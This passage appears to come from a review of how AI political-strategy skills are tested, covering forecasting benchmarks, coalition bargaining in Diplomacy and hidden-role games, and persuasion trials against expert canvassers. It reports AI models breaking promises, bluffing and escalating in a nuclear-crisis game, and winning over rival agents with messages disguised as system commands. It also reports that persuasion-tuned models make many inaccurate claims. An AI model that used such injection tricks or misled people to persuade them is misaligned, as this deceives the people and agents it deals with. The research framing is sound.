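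The results for politics alone could differ. Metaculus also asks about sport, space and cryptocurrencies, and it breaks down the spring scores by question format, not by subject. The bots did somewhat worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and somewhat better on numerical ones, but the samples were small. Many political questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a bill will pass or a minister will resign.

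A system can also forecast well without much insight into people. Telling the Future attributes AI's success mainly to research, because an agent can do in half an hour what would take a person a week and support almost every step with past frequencies. For one cup question, an agent read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's election board. Such research is useful to a strategist, but it isn't the social modelling in the 2023 definition. In the car park example, a bot could forecast the vote accurately from the council's minutes without knowing why the newcomer follows his colleague.

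### Predicting particular actors

A strategist needs to know how particular organisations and people will fare and respond. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this on AI policy, using a collection of 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents. A model predicts whether a policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will materially affect, and whether it will help or harm each of them. The benchmark doesn't score the positions that actors take. Test cases date from 2024 or later, and the main model is a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data end in September 2021, so it could not have read about the outcomes.

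The results on predicting whether policies pass are weaker than they look. Le and colleagues use balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on policies that passed with accuracy on policies that failed, so random guessing scores 0.5. The model reached 0.80 from the policy alone and 0.89 when it also had a dated list of the events leading up to it. But a rule that used only the jurisdiction reached 0.86. Most of the model's apparent political judgement could therefore come from some legislatures passing a far larger share of their bills than others.

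Identifying the affected actors was harder. A model without special training scored 0.39 when it considered all the actors together, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed actors and false alarms. When separate copies each played one actor, the score fell to 0.28, because the copies labelled their own actor as affected far too often. Considering all the actors together also worked better for predicting whether a policy would help or harm an actor, scoring 0.77 against 0.65. Effects are often relative, since a rule that restricts one company may benefit its rivals.

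Examples of past behaviour improved predictions more reliably than descriptions of the actors did. When Le and colleagues added detailed profiles of the actors' interests, the help-or-harm score rose from 0.64 to 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.56 to 0.64 for Qwen, but fell from 0.61 to 0.45 for DeepSeek. Adding examples of how comparable actors had fared and behaved under earlier measures removed much of this instability and produced scores of up to 0.74. If this carries over to the council, the group would learn more from how its councillors voted on the last parking scheme than from a description of their values.

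Models would also predict best where the public record is fullest. Le and colleagues acknowledge that public records capture lobbying and lawsuits better than private negotiation, where many coalitions form. An assessor also can't learn much about current models from GPT-3.5's scores. Newer models are more capable, but their training data may include the outcomes, and very few policies have failed recently enough to rule this out. Le and colleagues have therefore recorded 68 predictions about pending bills, which they can score after the current US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

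Researchers also predict how groups of people will answer surveys by asking a model to reply as a member of the group. Le and colleagues cite studies in which the simulated opinions were too similar to each other, failed to match those of the real groups and were politically biased. They also cite a review of 35 studies of simulated people, 15 of which judged the simulations only by whether they seemed plausible. Too much agreement would be a serious fault in political strategy, because a strategist whose simulated party always united behind its leader would miss the rebels whose votes decide the outcome.

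A model can instead forecast the survey's result. In July 2026, political scientists rated American democracy 60 out of 100 on average in Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Human forecasters on Metaculus expected the experts' rating to fall to 51 by the end of the year, while AI systems from Mantic and FutureSearch each predicted 56. The later survey will show which forecast was closer, but one question is far too few to rank the forecasters.

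Predicting the results of experiments is more demanding. Suppose researchers show half of a random sample a leaflet about a square's benefits to local shops and the other half a leaflet about children's safety, then ask everyone whether they support the square. The model has to predict the difference in support between the halves. Since chance decided who saw which leaflet, that difference comes from the leaflets, and a model earns no credit for predicting only how popular squares are. *InterveneBench* (2026) takes a step toward this kind of test by evaluating how well models reason about interventions in real social systems and design studies to measure them.

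### Predicting an event and knowing how to change it

A forecaster can predict events accurately and still give bad advice. Imagine records of 200 councillors, half friendly to a proposal and half doubtful. Campaigners visited 20 of the friendly councillors and 80 of the doubtful ones, who needed more persuading. A visit raised the chance of a yes vote from 90 to 95 per cent among friendly councillors and from 30 to 45 per cent among doubtful ones. Overall, about 55 per cent of visited councillors would vote yes, compared with 78 per cent of those not visited, so a forecaster who relied on that correlation could wrongly advise against visits.

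Of the 100 councillors who were visited, 55 would be expected to vote yes (19 friendly and 36 doubtful), compared with 78 of the 100 who were not (72 friendly and 6 doubtful). A model given only data on visits and votes should forecast a 55 per cent chance of a yes vote after a visit and a 78 per cent chance without one. Those forecasts would get the best Brier score possible with that information, but a campaign that treated them as advice would stop visiting councillors and lose votes.

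A conditional question asks how likely B is if A happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute told the blog's author that the systems had probably improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters.

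One possible remedy is to add more conditions. If the model also has data on which councillors were friendly, it can compare councillors who were similarly friendly, and the benefit of a visit appears. According to the blog, an AI could with little effort work through a thousand combinations of circumstances, which no human would attempt. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The method also fails if the model leaves out a circumstance that matters, which in politics may be a private promise.

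Simulated worlds let researchers measure the effect of a change directly, because they can rerun the same world with only that change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) includes small pilots of this method in a strategy game, with changes such as switching a player's government to a republic. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 about that switch made its forecasts much worse, while a dummy condition that changed nothing left them about as accurate as before. This suggests that the model struggled with the consequences of the change rather than the wording, but the paper stresses that the pilots are not a final benchmark.

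The effects of unfamiliar actions seem even harder to predict. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict the response of simulated systems to an event. Models did well when the event repeated values from the history they had seen, but much worse when its values fell outside the range in that history. They also did worse when several things changed at once. The systems weren't political, but political strategists often want to try actions their opponents haven't seen before.

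A test of strategy would have to include questions about actions. One design, proposed here, would give the model a real situation, a goal, a budget and a list of possible actions that includes doing nothing. The model would state the chance of success under each action, then choose one. Its score for the choice would be the true chance of success under the best action minus the true chance under the chosen action.

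Suppose the council motion's true chance of passing is 40 per cent if the group does nothing, 42 per cent with a petition, 55 per cent with an offer on parking, and 35 per cent with a rally that provokes the opponents. One model correctly forecasts 40 per cent if the group does nothing, but recommends the petition, which leaves the chance 13 percentage points lower than the parking offer would. Another wrongly forecasts 50 per cent, but recommends the parking offer. The first model recommends the worse strategy but gets the better expected Brier score on the do-nothing forecast, 0.24 against 0.25, where lower is better.

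The true chances could come from randomised experiments with results that are not yet published. The cases should include some where past correlations are misleading, as with the visits, and some where the best action has no precedent. Experienced campaigners should answer the same questions with and without the model so that the tester can estimate uplift.

Such experiments would test only part of the skill. Campaigns can randomise letters and visits across hundreds of districts, but nobody can rerun a party's leadership contest with a different offer to the runner-up. For decisions like that, a tester would have to use a simulation, and the score would depend on how well the simulation represents the people involved.

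## Testing bargaining and coalition-building among many parties

Simulation is better suited to testing bargaining than most other political skills, because a tester can replay a negotiation many times with different players or rules. Suppose three parties hold 49, 48 and 3 seats in a 100-seat parliament, and a government needs 51. Any two of them have enough seats to govern, so the party with 3 seats has as much bargaining power as the party with 49.

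The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, measures this power. Parties can join a coalition one at a time in different orders. In each order, the party that first brings the total to 51 is pivotal, and a party's index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. Parties A (49), B (48) and C (3) can join in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Any two parties have a majority together, but none has one alone, so whichever joins second is pivotal. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third. *Voting Power*, a text from the University of Bayreuth, gives a similar example in which three council members with 48, 37 and 15 per cent of the votes have equal power because each needs just one ally.

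Now suppose A gains a seat from B, so the parties hold 50, 47 and 3. B and C together have only 50 seats, so they can't govern without A. A is pivotal in four orders (BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), while B and C are pivotal in one each. C's index has fallen from one third to one sixth, although C still has 3 seats.

A tester could use these two parliaments to check whether a model can identify how much bargaining power each party has and act on that assessment. The model would play C and bargain over ten ministries with two scripted parties that each take the best deal available. Before the talks, the tester would ask the model how strong each party is. A model that assesses bargaining power correctly should demand more in the first parliament than in the second, and should use an offer from A to get a better one from B. A model that judges power by seat numbers would ask for the same small share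 in both. The tester should also disguise the problem, perhaps as a vote among shareholders, because the textbook version may be in the model's training data.

The index doesn't account for what the parties want. If C's members would never serve with B, C can't credibly threaten to join B, and A can offer C much less. A test should include a case like this to detect a model that has only learned to answer "one third each".

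Bargaining over several rounds is harder to work out. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) analyses three legislators, Alice, Bob and Carol, who take turns to propose how to divide a sum. A proposal needs two votes, and if all three proposals fail, each legislator gets a default payment. Suppose the sum is 100 and the defaults are 10 for Alice, 20 for Bob and 40 for Carol. Carol, who proposes last, would buy Alice's vote for 10 and keep 90. Bob, who proposes second, would also buy Alice's vote for 10, since Carol would hold out for 90. That would leave Carol with nothing, so Alice, who proposes first, can win Carol's vote with a token payment, even though Carol has the highest default and proposes last. But if Alice isn't sure that everyone will reason this far ahead, she may hedge by offering more or by sharing with both, so a generous offer from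 a model is not always a mistake.

### Cicero in Diplomacy

Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, has long been the main test with more players. Seven players compete for supply centres, the regions that count towards victory. Each turn they negotiate, in public or in private, and then submit their orders at the same time. One player's army can support another's attack, so allies are valuable, but players are free to break their promises.

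Early Diplomacy programs negotiated in a simplified code. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, negotiated in ordinary English, using a language model paired with a separate planning system. In an online league against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game.

A player who moves armies very well can win while negotiating badly, so these results didn't show how much Cicero's messages helped. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by restricting what Cicero could say. Copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other, and in each game only three of the seven could send messages. Depending on the game, those three could write freely, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games. Playing as France instead of Russia was worth 2.8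 supply centres, while the best messaging condition was worth 0.2 more than random messages, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Copies of the same system may have little information to exchange, so games with people are better evidence. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 such games, each with two to four people and with Cicero in the remaining places. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 if every place had an equal chance of winning.

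To measure persuasion, researchers asked human players to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient's final orders included it and the original plan did not. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero's suggestions to people. Cicero therefore seems to have won more through tactics than through negotiation. About four in five of the successes flagged by the software that matched messages to moves were real.

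### Language models in Diplomacy

Cicero needed special training on Diplomacy, whereas later tests mostly use general-purpose models. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave each model a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. The model under test always played France, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. It played 20 games, each ending no later than the game year 1925, with three rounds of negotiation.

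A model's score is the number of years it survives plus the number of supply centres it holds at the end, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 41.2, Kimi-K2 scored 40.6, and Gemma-3-12B came last with 29.4. Judging by these scores, surviving to 1925 is worth 25 points, so even o3 earned more than half its score by surviving.

Of the top two models, Kimi-K2 was almost level with o3 in the full game but 3.1 points behind when players couldn't send messages. This result fits Duffy and colleagues' earlier suspicion that o3's good relations with other powers made it reluctant to take their territory. If they are right, a model can score lower in the full game for looking after its alliances, even though doing so would help it in a parliament where the same parties meet again next year.

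The results also depended heavily on the instructions. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with basic instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that pushed it to attack. A low score can therefore reflect weak elicitation.

Broken promises are also hard to interpret. Duffy and colleagues used one copy of GPT-4o to find each promise and another to check it against the orders that followed. Across four models, average rates of broken promises ranged from 35 to 51 per cent. But some of this apparent betrayal was probably incompetence, because the checker counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and between 6 and 14 per cent of models' orders in the main test were invalid. Models often got support orders wrong, and they broke 66 to 76 per cent of their promises of support.

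*SPIN-Bench* (2025) first has a model play France in Diplomacy against six passive powers, without negotiation. This is a useful check of basic competence before the model faces other agents. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies focus on the final result and neglect the conversation. It sorts messages by negotiating tactic, which could help show why a model won an ally.

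Ordinary Diplomacy has a single winner, so every alliance is temporary. Welfare Diplomacy, a 2023 variant, also rewards players for spending on domestic welfare instead of armies, so several can do well at once. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes the Welfare Diplomacy study as one of the early studies that put off-the-shelf models into games with several agents. The variant is a better test of whether a model can sustain an agreement that benefits everyone, while ordinary Diplomacy is better for testing whether it can tell when an ally is about to turn on it.

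### Games with hidden roles

Werewolf and Mafia are versions of the same game, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team. The hostile team removes a player each night, and the whole group debates and votes someone out each day. This isolates deception and its detection in a group that has to reach a decision. The games leave out most of what political parties bargain over, because the players have no policies or offices to trade.

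Some of these tests include people. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), human players won 45.2 per cent of their games, while a baseline agent that used ReAct, a common design, won 20 per cent. The human player voted against the ReAct agent in almost nine games out of ten. In games among AI agents, the werewolves won much more often than the villagers, whichever model was playing. *CaM-Wolf* attributes this mainly to the agents' difficulty in weighing incomplete information. A model that does well as a werewolf may therefore be winning because its opponents are gullible.

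*Time to Talk* (2025) put an agent into Mafia games in which players could write whenever they liked. Afterwards, 59.6 per cent of the people correctly identified the agent. Random guesses among several players would have been right much less often, although the paper presents the result as a sign that people struggled. The most talkative players were also the most likely to be voted out, so an agent that writes too much could do badly even if it lies well.

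*Game Arena* (2026) used Werewolf to study which models work well together. Its eight models can form 28 pairs, and one pair beats another if both its members win a game that both members of the other pair lose. Many comparisons were missing, and the rankings were inconclusive. Ranking larger coalitions would require even more games, since eight models can form 56 groups of three and 70 groups of four.

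### Bargaining over known payoffs

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tests something much closer to the three-party parliament. One model plays three representatives, each of whom tries to get the most points for its own group. One representative requests a plan, another chooses a single plan to put to the vote, and then all three vote. If the vote fails, every group gets a fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

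| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan 2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Plan 3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 |

All three had to agree. The proposer offered plan 2, the representative who had requested plan 1 voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The proposer got 41 points, but it could have offered plan 4, which would have given it 57 and left both other groups better off than the fallback.

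The same mistake was common across 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model. In every game, two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about 30 times, but the model offered one 6 times. When the proposer could also see how many groups each plan would benefit, it offered one 31 times, which is hardly better than chance.

The same model made no such mistakes as a voter. Across both versions of the experiment, the representatives approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. Voting was easier, because voters saw a direct comparison between their own payoff and the fallback. Even so, the model could recognise a bad deal when voting, yet as the proposer it kept offering deals that another copy was bound to reject. In the car park example, the proposer would know that the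 veteran councillor cares about parking fees and still offer him a plan that abolishes them.

In a separate study with GPT-4.1, Ali compared voting rules in games where the groups' interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and each left one group worse off. Only 2 passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone. A skilled coalition-builder under majority rule would find two groups that can gain at the expense of the third, so a tester has to decide in advance whether to measure skill or fairness.

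These games cleanly measure whether a proposer takes others' votes into account. They leave out private information, repeated offers and promises about the future. The tests covered only two models, both released in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Simulated coalition talks and crises

Real coalition talks cover far more than four plans. Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, used a language model to represent each party. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, also traced each clause of a simulated agreement back to the party it came from. They recreated the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, with one agent for each of the three parties that formed the real government: N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld.

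Each agent was a copy of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, with extra training on one party's manifesto. Van Mulders and colleagues added this training because developers teach ordinary chatbots to be neutral and agreeable, which makes them poor partisans. They cite PoliCon, a test based on 2,225 European Parliament records, in which models without such training favoured the positions of dominant parties. A model with that bias would be especially likely to undervalue the party with 3 seats.

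The agents negotiated over 22 policy areas, with four rounds for each. N-VA's model also served as the formateur, the negotiator who drafts the agreement. The three parties held 35, 19 and 16 of the parliament's 124 seats. No two of them together had the 63 seats needed for a majority, so each could have blocked this government. With no other possible partners, each would have had a power index of one third, even though N-VA had more than twice as many seats as Open Vld. N-VA could have a higher index only because of the deals it could make with parties outside the talks.

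Van Mulders and colleagues gave the formateur each party's Banzhaf index, a related measure of power based on how often a party's departure would cost a coalition its majority. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether a model could work out for itself how much power each party has. In early trials, a formateur without partisan training favoured moderate parties even when it had these figures, so telling a model which parties have power is evidently not enough to make it bargain accordingly.

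Across three runs, N-VA had 40 per cent of the influence on the agreement, CD&V had 32 per cent and Open Vld had 28 per cent. A party's score rises with how fully the agreement keeps its manifesto promises, but a clause on animal welfare counts as much as one on education. About 10 per cent of the simulated provisions matched the real agreement, and another 36 per cent matched it in part. These figures are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as copying promises straight from the manifestos. Gemma 3 was released six years after the talks, so its training data may include the real agreement. Another AI model judged the matches, and Van Mulders and colleagues have not yet checked its judgements against those of human experts.

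*Digital Pantheon* gives some evidence about how models combine party programmes, but it does not test how they choose partners. It started with the three parties that had actually governed together, so none of them could threaten to leave and form a different coalition.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied bargaining under threat. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to nuclear war. The design makes bluffing easy to measure and lets a researcher compare each forecast with the decision that followed.

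Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other two models. Against GPT-5.2, it won all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. Six games are too few to establish a pattern, but they show how much a ranking can depend on one feature of the scenario. The models responded to threats more often by escalating than by complying, and none chose accommodation or withdrawal. Each game had only two players, so nobody could mediate, change sides or build a coalition. Payne's results are therefore more about credibility and threats than about politics among many parties.

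### When the opponents are models too

Most of these results come from models playing against models, and beating a model is weak evidence that a system could outmanoeuvre people. Self-play, in which a model faces only copies of itself, can't even show how good the model is. If seven identical copies play Diplomacy and every game has one winner, each copy wins one game in seven on average, however well the model plays.

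A model can also win by exploiting weaknesses in other models that people don't have. In one of Duffy and colleagues' experiments, a model tried to win over hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies worked 11 per cent of the time, and messages disguised as a system command worked 31 per cent. A human negotiator would have no reason to obey such a message. A tester who recorded only the change in allegiances could mistake the success of these messages for diplomatic skill.

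Ratings from such games are also relative. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that a Mafia tournament rates models against each other, so their ratings can't be compared with human ability. The paper has an AI model read transcripts of human and AI games and guess who belongs to the hostile team. This puts people and models on the same scale, but the scale measures how well they fool an AI model rather than a person.

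People may also behave differently when they know they are facing a machine. Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players that Cicero was in the game, and by the end most could identify it fairly reliably. The players marked about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2 per cent of their messages to each other. They also suspected lies from Cicero twice as often as from other people, although it broke fewer commitments. An AI negotiator with a good record could still struggle to find allies if people distrust it for being an AI.

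Language models may behave differently from people in a crisis. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns that AI agents are not state leaders, bureaucracies or publics, and argues that they are useful because they let researchers vary one condition at a time across many games. *TradeWar* (2026), a test of trade negotiation, likewise describes itself as limited in scope and not meant for prediction.

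Cost partly explains why tests so often leave out human players. Duffy and colleagues could test a model for $15 to $250. Wongkamjan and colleagues paid each player at least $70 for a game of about three hours, or more than $4,800 for the 69 human places. Testers with limited budgets could use games between models to find promising strategies, then pay experienced people to play against only the best ones. An experienced person should also play from the same starting position as the model, because the advantage of playing as France in Diplomacy was much larger than any effect of Cicero's messages.

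### Politics without fixed rules

Even with human opponents, these tests would have another limit, because the tester decides who plays, what they may do and what counts as winning. In politics, people compete over all three. Suppose party A, in the parliament of 49, 48 and 3, doesn't want to give C the ministries it demands. A could persuade one of B's members to defect, which would give A 50 seats and halve C's index. It could try to raise the threshold for forming a government to 52, which would have the same effect, because A and C could still reach it but B and C could not. Or it could ask C's members only to abstain, and then win votes by 49 to 48 without giving them any ministries. The first two moves can't succeed in a game with fixed seats and a fixed threshold, and the third can't succeed in one that requires a formal coalition. All three change the choices that others face, which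 is what Riker meant by heresthetic.

Success is also harder to define outside a game. A small party that wins three ministries has done well by most scoring rules, but it may lose half its voters at the next election for joining an unpopular government, and might have gained more by staying in opposition. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) builds its games from records of real negotiations, which could make the parties' interests more realistic, but someone still has to turn those interests into points before a computer can score the result.

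Testers could let a model try moves that the rules don't list by having a human umpire decide what happens, as in some war games. The model could then look for defectors, propose a new voting rule or bring in an outside party. But umpires might disagree about whether a defector would really switch sides, so several would have to judge the same moves independently to show whether a model did better because of its strategy or because its umpire was more generous.

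## Testing persuasion in experiments with people

Researchers can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, so they don't need an umpire to judge the result. Political scientists have long tested advertisements and doorstep canvassing this way. Replacing the canvasser with an AI model hardly changes the method, so there is now far more evidence about how models persuade people than about how they bargain with them.

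### How a persuasion trial works

A typical trial has five steps:

1. Each participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers often average several questions, because a single answer is noisy.
2. A computer assigns each participant at random to talk to an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a partner who discusses something unrelated.
3. The two exchange typed messages, usually for about ten minutes.
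4. The participant answers the same questions again.
5. Weeks or months later, the researchers repeat the questions to find out how much of the change has lasted.

Suppose 900 people take part in a trial on the statement "The town should turn its main car park into a public square", with 300 in each group. The table gives invented average scores.

| Group | Before | After | Change | One month later | Change since the start |
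|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 44 | 58 | +14 | 50 | +6 |
| Human persuader | 45 | 53 | +8 | 48 | +3 |
| Control | 46 | 48 | +2 | 47 | +1 |

The control group's score rose by 2 points although nobody argued for the square, perhaps because the questions made people think about it. The AI's effect is therefore 14 − 2 = 12 points and the human persuaders' effect is 8 − 2 = 6, so the AI's advantage is 6 points. A month later the AI's effect is 6 − 1 = 5 points, or 42 per cent of the original 12.

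Random assignment makes the comparison fair, as in the earlier example of leaflets about the square. Researchers usually fit a regression that predicts each person's final score from their starting score and their group. This gives much the same answer as subtracting averages, but more precisely.

Precision also depends on the number of people. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI's 6-point advantage runs from about 3 to 9. Measuring an effect to within half a point would take about 12,000 people in each group.

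An effect measured in points doesn't translate directly into votes. An average shift of 12 could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that one person in five moved by 60 and nobody else moved. Someone who goes from 10 to 30 still opposes the square, while someone who goes from 48 to 52 has changed sides.

### Contests with debaters and canvassers

An AI's advantage over human persuaders means little if the humans are unskilled or don't care about the result. So Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited experts and paid them to win. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported the work. The team preregistered all four, recording its methods and planned analyses before collecting data, so it couldn't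 choose an analysis afterwards to suit the results.

The 295 human persuaders included ordinary participants, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts chose their issues, did research beforehand and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

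The AI models were more persuasive than the ordinary participants and all the experts. The comparison with canvassers is especially useful because they persuade strangers for a living. The 19 who took part had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and they received the issues a week in advance. They moved opinion by 6.9 points relative to the control group. The AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.3 to 7.5), so its total effect was nearly twice theirs.

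Hackenburg and colleagues gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at key moments, but the AI still won. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace in the first experiment, an average of 51 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

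Models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day to bring each model's final average to 51 words. If E is the debaters' average length (51 words), M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations already collected, the next target is (E − pM)/(1 − p). For example, a model that averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of conversations would get a target of (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words.

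The tie suggests that the unconstrained AI won largely by saying more in the time available, and the set-up increased that advantage. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. A campaigner working by text message could paste paragraphs written earlier. Fifty-one words in 92 seconds is about 33 words a minute, including time to read and think, whereas people speak at well over 100. Experts might therefore do better face to face, where they could also use their voice and manner, but these experiments didn't test that.

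Dropouts could also have distorted the comparison, because in the first two experiments people talking to a human were more likely to leave before giving a final rating. But no more than about 5 per cent of participants left in any experiment, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers allowed for the possibility that dropouts had biased the results in its favour.

The fourth experiment used real money, because people can change an opinion on a form without giving anything up. Participants talked either to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the June 2026 version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence relative to the control group and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, so the AI was nearly three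 times as effective. In the November revision, it was more than three times as effective.

The difference between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is more certain than the ratio. In the June version, the AI's effect was 10.8 pence larger, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1. The canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from nothing to 12.8 pence, and small changes in that figure change the ratio a lot. The sums were also tiny. The firm's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each, while the study's participants were giving from a bonus they had just received for taking part.

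### Why the models persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the quantity of information as the explanation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the version with limits on length and speed made about 12. The limits lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as far.

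Across the kinds of human and AI persuader, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The analysis used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 to 20 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After allowing for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

This does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers never varied the number of claims while holding everything else constant, and the constrained AI also wrote less and replied more slowly. Interested participants might both prompt a persuader to make more claims and be easier to convince. In the donation experiment, participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so information may not be the only reason it was persuasive.

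An earlier study provides stronger evidence because it assigned different persuasion strategies at random. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which appeared in *Science* that December, tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and 707 political issues. They compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
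|---|---|
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best of the eight instructions the researchers tried, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. On average, each extra factual claim went with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

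The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At every turn, it chose from at least 12 drafts. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o that was then far larger and more expensive to run. An outside group with modest resources could therefore have a persuader about as good as a leading company's product, although it would still have to find an audience.

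The small gain from tailoring is surprising, because political strategy depends on understanding particular people. But the trials gave the models only facts such as a participant's age, party and stated reasons for their view, which is much less than a campaigner knows about a councillor. A model can also learn about people by talking to them. Survey participants also had nothing to bargain for, whereas knowing that the veteran councillor worries about parking fees is valuable mainly because the residents' group can offer to protect those fees.

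Conversation itself had no clear benefit in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), where neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one on controversial issues in the United States. This result may be compatible with those above, since a smaller trial could easily miss a gain of three points. The evidence that models can change opinions is more consistent than the evidence about which format works best.

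### What persuasion costs in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the 2025 conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. With the same instruction, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

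The researchers also estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of less than one across all the set-ups they tested.

False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims worked better than accurate ones. A model pushed to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones. If so, developers could reduce the inaccuracy without losing much persuasive effect, and a campaign would gain little from lying.

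Accuracy also varied between models in the 2026 experiments. Some were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. For an assessor, the useful comparison is between the AI's accuracy and that of whatever it would replace, since ordinary political advocacy is often selective or misleading too.

### Opinions about candidates

Many voters are more attached to a party or candidate than to any view on pensions, so Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) appeared in *Nature*, also in December 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's notice of the paper quotes its conclusion that such conversations can "meaningfully change voter attitudes and voting intentions".

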